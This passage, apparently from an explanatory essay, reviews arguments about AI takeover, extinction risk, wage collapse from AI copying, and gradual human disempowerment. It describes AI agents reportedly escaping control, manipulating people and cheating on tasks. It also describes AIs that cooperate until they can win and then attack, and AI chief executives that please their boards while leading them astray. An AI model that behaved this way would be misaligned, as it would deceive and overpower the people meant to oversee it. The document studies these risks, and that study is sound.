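| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it values the crash most. A flaw like this can have little effect in a weak system and still dominate the behaviour of a strong one. In one version of the model, if all states start out equally likely, the probability of each is proportional to e^(*kg*), where *g* is the agent's value for that state and *k* is its optimising power. The chance of a crash is then 25% when *k* is 0, 31% when *k* is 1, 70% when *k* is 10, and over 99% when *k* is 50.

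This partly supports MIRI's third premise. The theorem shows that disastrous values can pass the test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them. An agent that slightly undervalued one of the detours would also pass, and it would run the junction perfectly. Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should train a system carefully and also limit how hard it optimises. For example, the system could pick at random from its best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the one it rates highest.

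### Why the wrong goals would be deadly

MIRI's fourth premise is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Bostrom had already argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and resist correction. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could kill us without attacking. If it built machines that built more machines, their heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. It would also have a reason to get rid of people deliberately, since they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

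MIRI compares advanced AI, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than we do and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Their experiments wouldn't speed up by the same factor, but MIRI expects the scientists to work like designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive.

Some people hope that a superintelligence would trade with us, since even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone weaker. MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to need human labour, but a superintelligence might spare people for other reasons.

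A gradual takeoff also weakens this premise, since an AI that still has equals may gain more by compromising than by fighting. MIRI answers that such an AI would cooperate until it could win, then attack. The fifth premise is that governments can still prevent this by halting work on superintelligence worldwide.

### What the authors said a year later

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026. It says that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. It also describes a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people. By its account, swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and they investigated their own mortality. The swarms were wiped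 out and started again several times over the summer.

These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can pursue goals nobody intended, and that resources and access are useful to them in doing so. They are much weaker evidence for the fourth premise, because the agents didn't defeat anyone who was trying to stop them. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff could say that failures should arrive this way, while people can still deal with them. MIRI anticipated this argument, saying that the first systems to try deception will be bad at it and that observers will wrongly conclude deception isn't a threat. MIRI may be right, but if clumsy rebellions support the premise and good behaviour is also consistent with it, because a patient schemer would behave well, it's hard to say what evidence would count against it.

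Soares has not become more hopeful. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) argues that people must act on the warning signs immediately. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. His estimate is lower than MIRI's 90%, but the two are compatible because his covers only ten years and leaves room for governments to act.

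Christiano, who had doubted that a single project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, has also become more worried about the near future. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Four ways a takeover could end

A takeover by misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, and note that a future with successors to humanity needs separate treatment. A deliberate handover to such successors isn't a takeover, but it could put the same beings in charge as a takeover would.

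| Endpoint | Who or what remains | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans | Why nobody survives anywhere |
| Irreversible collapse | Humans without a working civilisation | Why they could never rebuild enough of one |
| Survival without power | Humans, perhaps rich and healthy | Why they could never regain influence |
| Handover to successors | AIs that people chose to put in charge, with or without humans | Whether people could take the decision back, and whether it is a loss |

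Extinction is permanent, but showing that it would happen is harder. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. An AI that destroyed every government and power grid would still need a way to reach everyone else. MIRI's scenario of an overheated planet meets this requirement because nobody could hide from the heat, while a cyberattack on banks would not.

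For the two endpoints that have survivors, it is hard to show that the outcome is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a long disruption, however terrible, doesn't prove permanence, and that one must explain why recovery would remain impossible. If an AI takeover failed but wrecked industry, a few million survivors might take a thousand years to rebuild, which would be a horrifying loss but not a permanent one. A successful takeover gives much better reason to expect permanence, because a superintelligence that stays in charge can prevent anyone from building a rival.

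These endpoints can overlap, so treating them as independent can give the wrong total risk. Suppose a disaster carries a 20% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of irreversible collapse and a 40% chance of permanent disempowerment. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives a 34% chance of avoiding all three. But if the endpoints never occur together, the chance is 10%, and if extinction and collapse occur only alongside disempowerment, it is 60%.

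### How many people would die?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates what would happen to people if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He wrote the notes quickly and warns that the topic is very speculative.

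Greenblatt agrees with MIRI that AIs with total power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of building industry. But he thinks even a very slight reason to spare people could be enough, because doing so would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, which are computer emulations of their brains, might take about a trillionth.

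The AIs might care slightly about people because of something they picked up in training. A reader who replied to the notes gave an example. Suppose an AI loses one point for every human it kills, gains 1,000 points from each star it uses for itself, and gains only 10 from each star it gives to humans. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. That is a small fraction of the hundred billion or more stars in our galaxy, but the AI would still accept a short delay to keep people alive. It would never give them a star, though, so they would survive without power.

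The AIs might also spare us because they expect to meet aliens who would reward them for keeping humans alive. MIRI's horse analogy doesn't rule out this kind of trade, because humans wouldn't have to offer anything. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same.

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people at 85%, and the chance that this concern wouldn't be enough, if it existed, at 20%. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, several AIs might be in an industrial race in which none could risk slowing down, or an AI might never get around to such a tiny priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that the concern exists and is enough. Greenblatt raises this to about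 75% because some AIs might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

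The last row assumes that expansion hasn't already caused extinction. It covers AIs that kill people to make victory easier or to hold on to power, and failed attempts along the way. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to his overall figure. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which brings expected deaths to about half the population.

The reader who gave the example of the stars accepted the structure of the argument but saw only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care about people even a little. The reader thought that if alignment went well enough to make an AI care about humans for their own sake, there would probably be no takeover. Partial success would more likely produce an AI that ran crude simulations of people praising it all day. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of the reader's range, his 68% falls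 to 10%, and a misaligned takeover would probably kill nearly everyone, as MIRI expects.

Most of this disagreement is about a single number that neither side has a good way to measure. The claim that an AI could spare people using few of its resources is much better supported than the claim that it would want to. Greenblatt doesn't think the answer should change what people do, since a takeover would leave the survivors without power and probably make the long-run future much worse.

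### Would AI successors be a catastrophe?

Some people think losing control to AI might not be bad. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the world much as children do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it.

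There is a moral case for succession even if it isn't inevitable. If a mind can love its friends, enjoy music and discover new mathematics, it seems arbitrary to say that its life matters less because it runs on silicon. AIs might also live well where humans can't live at all, such as in the space between stars. Parents don't usually think the future has gone wrong if their children outlive them and come to disagree with them. In a 2018 essay, Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if it doesn't share our preferences but we would still be happy about its flourishing.

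One objection is that we might not be able to recognise a good successor. An AI could talk movingly about its inner life without having one, and if we let it replace us, there might be nobody left to enjoy anything. A mistake would be very hard to reverse. Even someone who would welcome the right successors therefore has a strong reason to wait, since a few more decades of study would be a short delay compared with the millions of years that might follow.

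Other objections would apply even if the successors were wonderful. People alive now have their own plans, and a future full of happy machines wouldn't compensate them for being killed. Most of them never agreed to a handover, and it isn't clear that a company or a government could agree for them. Many people also want humanity to continue, along with its languages, families and religions. In the same way, they might grieve for a culture that vanished even if a happier one replaced it.

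Comparing AI successors to children works better for a handover than for a takeover. Parents raise their children and have some say in what they are like. Humans would not have chosen an AI that seized power as their successor, and its goals might be as empty as making paperclips. Someone can therefore favour succession and still fear a misaligned takeover as much as Yudkowsky does.

Suppose the last humans die of old age in 2300, though nobody forced them to stop having children. They leave behind billions of AIs that are certainly conscious, live happy lives and remember their makers fondly. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether the outcome is a triumph or a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about how well lives go, whoever is living them, has little to regret, but someone who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself has lost something that no number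 of happy AIs can replace.

Definitions don't settle the matter either. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction as an existential catastrophe because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they say that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification. Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the AIs, so human extinction alone wouldn't meet that part of it. Greenblatt excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out when they could have survived.

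More evidence about what the AIs feel could resolve some of this dispute. Most supporters of succession would change their minds if the AIs turned out to feel nothing. But proof that the AIs were happy wouldn't persuade someone who wants humanity to survive.

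## Many competing superintelligences: wages, copying and selection

If many superintelligences of similar strength arrive at about the same time, none may be able to take over, and the main threat to people would come from competition. In the multipolar chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines machine workers that are better and cheaper than people at almost every job. Human wages fall below what a person needs to live on, while income from capital grows enormously.

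*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes such a world in far more detail. Its workers are "ems", short for brain emulations. An em is a computer model of the connections in a scanned human brain, and it thinks and behaves as that person would. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson assumes ems are cheap and uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would follow.

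Hanson expected ems to arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. That now looks wrong, since AI agents can already finish a week of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the argument about wages depends only on being able to copy workers, so it applies to AI agents at least as well as to ems.

### Why copying drives wages down

Suppose a worker produces 50 dollars' worth of goods an hour, and a copy of that worker costs 2 dollars an hour to run. An employer who adds a copy gains 48 dollars an hour, so employers keep adding copies. Each new copy adds less than the one before, because they all share the same machines and buildings. Employers stop when one more copy would add only 2 dollars an hour. A human who does the same job then can't charge more than 2 dollars an hour.

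We can calculate how many copies this takes from a standard formula for output, Y = K^0.4 L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more hour of labour adds to output, which is 0.6(K/L)^0.4. If capital stays fixed, labour must grow by a factor of 25^2.5, or 3,125, for the wage to fall 25-fold, from 50 dollars to 2. Output then grows by a factor of 3,125^0.6, or 125. Capital income is always 40% of output in this formula, so it also grows 125-fold.

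If output starts at 100 and humans work the same hours as before, the income goes to:

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 60 | 2.4 |
| Copies (the cost of running them) | 0 | 7,497.6 |
| Owners of capital | 40 | 5,000 |
| Total | 100 | 12,500 |

Someone who used to earn $100,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work now earns $4,000. A neighbour whose investments used to pay $4,000 now receives $500,000. If food and rent cost $15,000 a year, the first person can't live without help, even though the economy produces 125 times as much as before.

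Bostrom compares human workers to the horses that were replaced by cars, but notes that people, unlike horses, own capital. He thinks even people who start with nothing could become very rich through welfare or charity, because even a small share of such an economy would be a large amount. In the table, a 5% tax on capital income would raise 250, more than four times what all human workers earned before. This figure doesn't show whether states would keep collecting and sharing that money once they no longer needed anyone's work.

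He also considers a much poorer future in which most people live on meagre savings or state subsidies and can't afford the advanced medicine available. In *Superintelligence 18*, another instalment of the reading guide, Grace doubts this is likely. She argues that people with some capital should do well unless somebody takes it or their numbers grow very fast.

### What happens when capital grows too

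Capital that earns 125 times its old return wouldn't stay fixed for long, because people would rush to build more of it. In the past, more capital has been good for workers, since each of them had more machines to use. But if capital doubles in the copying economy, the wage rises from 2 dollars to about 2.64, so employers make more copies. They keep going until labour has doubled too, which doubles output and brings the wage back to 2 dollars.

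For the same reason, the return on capital doesn't fall as capital accumulates. If capital paid 4% a year before copying, it now pays 500%. Owners who reinvested all of that return would double the economy about every seven weeks, if we ignore wear and tear. Hanson also expects the em economy to double every few weeks, but he bases this on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass and on the trend in past growth rates.

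Some things, such as land, can't be built in factories. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a more general formula, Y = AL^aK^b, in which *a* and *b* can add up to less than 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of λ, the wage is multiplied by λ^(a+b−1). The wage stays the same if *a* and *b* add up to 1, but if they add up to 0.9, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital cuts it in half, because a thousand times as many workers and machines share the same land. Epoch AI describes the argument as plausible but "not airtight", and doesn't predict that people will starve, since they could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

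Wages might not fall to the cost of hardware. Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage would also have to cover its share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Training that costs a million dollars adds a dollar per em if a million copies share it. Hanson expects almost all wages to be at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have become ems and there are 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds.

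A review also titled *The Age of Em* (2016) asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or only 1%. If wages were four times the $2 running cost, the human worker in our example would earn $16,000 a year, just enough for food and rent.

### What recent economic models add

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about wages without assuming brain emulations or a particular formula for output. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of as it grows, and "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

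As computing becomes abundant, machines take on every kind of bottleneck work. People may do some of this work alongside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but in either case they can't earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing. Wages therefore stop keeping up with economic growth, and labour's share of income tends towards zero.

That limit could be far away. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second, so computing would have to grow 80,000-fold to match them. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, and people would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

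Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In our table, however, human wages fall from 60 to 2.4. To set up such a zone, these workers would have to rent machines and buildings at 125 times the old price, because the copies use them too. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when inputs other than computing and labour are scarce, though the sum of wages and the income from those inputs still rises. In the table, the combined income of human workers and owners rises from 100 to 5,002.4, but a worker who owns nothing receives only the lower wage.

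Hanson, by contrast, expects wages' share of income to rise. They differ mostly because Hanson counts ems as workers, while Restrepo counts the computers that replace people as capital. Labour gets 60% of income in both columns of our table, but human workers end up with about 0.02%.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes rigorous discussion possible. But the definition assumes that enough computing can make up for anything a machine lacks. Restrepo asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have an AI that knew you perfectly and was available at any hour. The argument is persuasive for therapy, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for sport, where people pay to see what a human can do. Bostrom allows that some buyers might pay extra for things made by people, as they do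 now for handicrafts.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 17*, goes further and thinks smart machines will always complement people. He expects those who work well with machines to become very rich and to employ others as something like personal servants. That could support many people, but their livelihoods would depend on what the rich enjoy.

People could also keep doing physical work for longer. They move around and handle objects easily, but these tasks can take enormous amounts of computing, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's model and finds that people could keep some physical bottleneck work, and a significant share of income, for a long time. They would keep both forever only if machines could never do the work or computing stopped growing.

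Other models are more optimistic because they assume that machines and people need each other. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), AGI makes human workers more productive if the two are complements. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that, according to most estimates, firms have not found it easy to replace workers with equipment. This makes it harder for capital to take an ever larger share of income, which is the outcome the economist Thomas Piketty feared. But those estimates come from machines that needed people to operate them, so while they are good evidence about the next few years, they are weak evidence about a world where machines can do every job.

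At the other extreme, *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that human wages fall to zero when AGI replaces human labour, but its formula implies the opposite. The formula multiplies human labour by AGI labour, so human wages rise with more AGI labour and, in the usual case of diminishing returns, with less human labour. A model of replacement has to add the two kinds of labour, as the copying argument does.

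### Selection against minds that enjoy life

Competition would also affect what kinds of minds exist. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries that competition could eliminate everything we value about minds while leaving a complex and intelligent civilisation in place. Minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until nothing conscious was left. In *Superintelligence*, he calls a technologically advanced society with nobody to benefit from it "a Disneyland with no children". Alternatively, minds that spend time on friends and hobbies might lose out to minds that only work.

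AIs that do nothing but work could displace others with only a small advantage in growth. Suppose two kinds of AI begin with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a week, while the other spends a little on music and grows by 9%. After 500 weeks, or less than ten years, the music lovers have only about 1% of the total resources, even though nobody attacked them or banned music.

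They might avoid this by being patient. An AI that wants a galaxy full of music could reinvest everything now and start composing in a million years, and its rivals would gain no advantage over it in the meantime. But this only works if its values last that long and its copies share them. Patience also doesn't protect consciousness if minds without it can do the same work with fewer resources.

Families of minds could also protect themselves by limiting how many copies they make. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom expects the population to grow until resources run out if every new mind receives a share from a common pool. If parents have to provide for their own copies, a family that makes few of them can stay rich. Settling space wouldn't remove the need to limit copying. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so doubling the time makes it at most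 eight times as large, while a population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that competition isn't so hostile to what we value. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has taken over, because when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Competition also produced human kindness and love, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. It produced anger too, which helps to punish cheats.

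Beren thinks AIs might develop similar values if they have roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and the ability to communicate and remember how others behaved. Suppose an AI can gain 10 points by cheating a partner, but then loses the 1 point it would have made from each later trade. It does better to cheat if only five trades remain, but not if a thousand do. AIs that live indefinitely and never forget would therefore have strong reasons to be honest.

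The AIs might also be too clever to need values. For Beren, a rule like "don't steal" is a shortcut for minds that can't calculate every consequence, and an AI that could calculate them all would have no use for it. The condition of equal power is more worrying for people because we would be much weaker than the AIs, which could be fair to one another and indifferent to us. Plankton are good evidence that competition produces variety, but they don't show that the variety would include anyone able to enjoy it.

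### Hanson's defence of the em world

Hanson thinks the em world would be good by most standards. It would hold a vast number of people who find their lives worth living. Ems would work perhaps twelve hours a day for low wages, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Many would exist for a single task and then end, which they would see as forgetting an afternoon rather than dying. Humans would no longer earn wages or be the centre of attention, but their total wealth would grow quickly. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom we rarely kill or rob.

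He knows that many readers will dislike this world. He argues that foragers despised how farmers lived, and farmers despised how people lived in industrial society, so we should look at our descendants' lives from their own point of view before we disown them. If a reader still wants to disown them after that, he doesn't claim he can prove that reader wrong.

Commenters disagree about whether competition would leave ems with lives like these. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson said that low wages are compatible with luxurious surroundings, because virtual luxury is cheap. A reader replied that ems who care about luxury would lose out to ems who care only about the job. Econlib (2016) similarly asks why employers wouldn't mainly copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life. A second critique at Econlib (2016) concludes that ems would then differ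 little from other AI, so it is silly to discuss their love lives.

Hanson's best answer to Bostrom is that brains are too complicated to redesign, so ems would keep most of what makes us human. This answer is fairly good for ems but doesn't apply to AI that isn't copied from a brain. We have much less reason to think that such systems are conscious, and their makers can change them far more freely. Since AI has come before ems, Hanson's argument about wages has held up better than his reasons for thinking the result would be good.

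### Would many powers become one?

Bostrom doubts that a world with many superintelligences would stay that way. He suggests that a second leap in technology could give one of them the decisive strategic advantage that nobody gained from the first. If one of ten AIs with similar resources found a far better design for a mind, the superintelligences would repeat the race between the first AI projects.

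One power could also grow large without a breakthrough. Conquered land pays for more soldiers, yet the ancient Egyptians never ended up ruling the world. Beren's explanation is that a pharaoh had to rely on generals, who might try to take his place, and tax collectors, who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Hanson expects the copies of one emulated person, or "em", to form a "clan" whose members trust each other more than identical twins do today. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because a leader could run faster than everyone else.

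The other powers wouldn't have to wait for this to happen. Beren notes that being more powerful than any one rival is very different from being more powerful than all of them combined. A clan with 30% of the world's military strength might be the strongest and still lose if the others united against it. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of em cities and firms. His forecast for war is mixed, because poverty makes it more likely and the ems' greater age makes it less likely. Large cities would lead to fewer small wars but more big ones, and a single big war could be enough for conquest.

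A very large power might also break up. Its copies change as they have different experiences, and some might start to work for themselves, which Beren compares to cancer. Distance makes this harder to prevent, since a message to the nearest star takes more than four years. But a singleton doesn't have to think as one mind. If an AI can make copies that reliably keep its goals, it can rule distant places with little communication.

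The powers might instead unite by treaty. Bostrom thinks this could prevent wars and arms races, delay dangerous technologies and guarantee everyone a decent standard of living. The usual difficulty is preventing cheating, and AIs might be better at this than governments because they could inspect each other's code and perhaps read each other's thoughts. But a guaranteed standard of living would also require limits on copying, which somebody would have to enforce everywhere. An agency strong enough to do that might well be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it left its members free in most other ways, so a treaty meant to stop ruinous competition could end the multipolar world.

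A singleton that formed by agreement would probably have better values than one that won a race. Beren argues that minds that don't care about paperclips won't choose to merge with one that does, so a merged mind has to offer its members something they want. But the weaker members may have little choice, and humans would have only their property to bargain with.

Beren also suspects that the world may always end up with a singleton, because no one can escape one once it forms. If the chance of one forming stays at 1% a year, the chance that the world still has many powers is 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. If the yearly chance instead halves every century, because the powers get better at preventing conquest and have less reason to merge, there is about a 13% chance that no singleton ever forms.

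## People lose influence gradually, with no takeover

Even if no AI breaks a law, competition could push human wages towards the cost of running a machine. Some researchers think people could lose their political and cultural influence in much the same way, through thousands of decisions that each seemed sensible to whoever made them. People might still vote and own shares, but neither would change much. They would be disempowered, even though no one could identify who had taken their power or when.

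### Getting what we can measure

Christiano described an early version of this in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by noting that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. It's much harder to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because trial and error can't answer that. Machine learning will widen the gap between what we can achieve on the two kinds of goals, because it is extremely good at finding whatever raises a score.

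Suppose a police force uses AI to bring down reported crime. At first the number falls because the AI sends patrols to the right streets. Once those gains run out, the easiest way to lower it further may be to discourage people from reporting crimes. Officials notice and add a survey of how safe people feel, and the AI finds ways to make people feel safer than they are. Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by improving the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to do this without AI, and they have to judge that AI by some measure as well.

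Christiano calls this gradual loss of influence "going out with a whimper". Even well-informed people might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and the AI systems' actions would look a lot like today's corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

His account also has a sudden ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them more of it. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, so many automated systems might fail together that people couldn't regain control. Or a general might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it. Either would be an AI takeover, so the gradual loss of influence may only be the period before one.

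Christiano presents all of this as what happens if we fail to solve intent alignment. Later writers have mostly argued about whether people could lose their influence even if we solve it.

### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is to blame. The longest-running begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work, so they let it direct the staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind.

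Soon management software runs much of mining, construction and the utilities. The companies it runs negotiate with each other far faster than people can, and together they can make almost anything, so they no longer need to trade with anyone else. One of them develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

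So far almost everyone is better off, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Courts can't easily step in, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are benefiting from low prices. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

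Critch changes the details and gets the same ending. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. In a harmless example, a group is walking to a restaurant, and if one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than one member to stay away. Similarly, shutting down one company in the production web would achieve little, because its competitors would take over its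 business. He therefore wants researchers to study how companies and countries could agree to compete less fiercely, as well as how to align each system.

One admirer of the essay criticized it for assuming that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to dealing with machines. This might only slow the process, but a slower process would give regulators time they lack in Critch's version.

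Christiano put a more basic objection to Critch. He asked why shareholders would end up with nothing if each company's AI serves them. Their company, he argued, would automate as fully as the others and trade just as fast, but it would spend the proceeds on what they wanted, including food if it ran short.

Critch replied that boards would loosen their own control over AI chief executives. At first, the AI meets the directors often to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors ask for fewer, even after the AI warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but none can stop alone without putting its company at a disadvantage. Christiano answered that an AI is simply misaligned if it keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while knowingly leading the directors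 to their deaths.

They disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, so his chief executive can be fairly well aligned and become slightly less so each year. But they also disagree about how much a company would lose by looking after people, which we can roughly estimate. Suppose the growth rate of an owner's wealth is proportional to the share of income they reinvest. Most of the economy reinvests 99%, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this owner's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so their share of the total has fallen by less than a third.

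Christiano used a similar calculation to argue that competition of this kind is far too slow to starve anyone. Critch thinks the advantage of disregarding human values would be larger early on, when a country that did so could pull ahead within a few years and force its rivals to copy it. The arithmetic supports Christiano's view unless looking after people costs much more than a few per cent of income, or slows decisions enough to lose a war.

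### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues, whose 2025 paper gave gradual disempowerment its name, argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and one that treats them badly enough risks strikes, tax revolts and desertion. Cultures need people to make things, choose between them and pass them on.

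AI could remove each of these needs by offering a cheaper or better replacement, even for friends and artists. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and AIs improve only slowly. Managers, ministers and editors would have reasons to use fewer people, and those who refused would fall behind those who didn't.

Someone might hope to protect people's position in one system by using their strength in another, for example by voting for laws that preserve jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this would become harder over time, because a loss in one system causes losses in the others. One such loop runs as follows:

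1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper.
2. Taxes on wages fall, and taxes on AI companies' profits replace them.
3. The government now depends more on keeping those companies profitable than on keeping citizens willing to work.
4. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, with AI to help them do both.
5. The government relaxes the rules that kept people in certain jobs, and fewer voters object than would have before.
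6. Companies replace more workers, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on profits. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose $40 billion, or 40% of its revenue, even if profits held up. After automation, wage taxes bring in $20 billion and profit taxes bring in $200 billion, so the same strike would cost the government $10 billion, or less than 5% of its revenue. The government has more than twice as much money to spend on its citizens, but they have much less power to pressure it by striking.

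Governments that live off oil revenue are a rough precedent, since they can often ignore what their citizens want. But people also have influence that doesn't come from work. Retired people pay little tax on wages, but politicians in democracies still court them because they vote. So the argument depends heavily on the fourth and fifth steps, in which companies and governments become so good at shaping opinion that voting no longer protects people. The evidence for those steps is weaker than the evidence that companies will replace workers when doing so is profitable.

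*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that citizens could lose their leverage this way, but questions why the people at the top would lose theirs too. If AI remains aligned with those who run the leading companies and states, then executives, officials and large shareholders should stay in charge. Power would become concentrated in a few hands without anyone planning a coup.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that leaders face competition too, so a president who insists on understanding every decision will lose out to one who delegates to AI. This argument is convincing if there are thousands of competitors, but less so if only two countries and a handful of companies matter, because so few leaders could more easily agree to keep some decisions for themselves. Even then, everyone else may be little better off than if machines held the power.

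Kulveit and colleagues say gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that other users would want. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe results from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

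Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and each problem it fails to fix lowers that limit by 2. A shock of size 3 would do it no lasting harm today. After four unsolved problems the limit would be 2, and the same shock would bring the society down, mostly because of the problems it had failed to fix.

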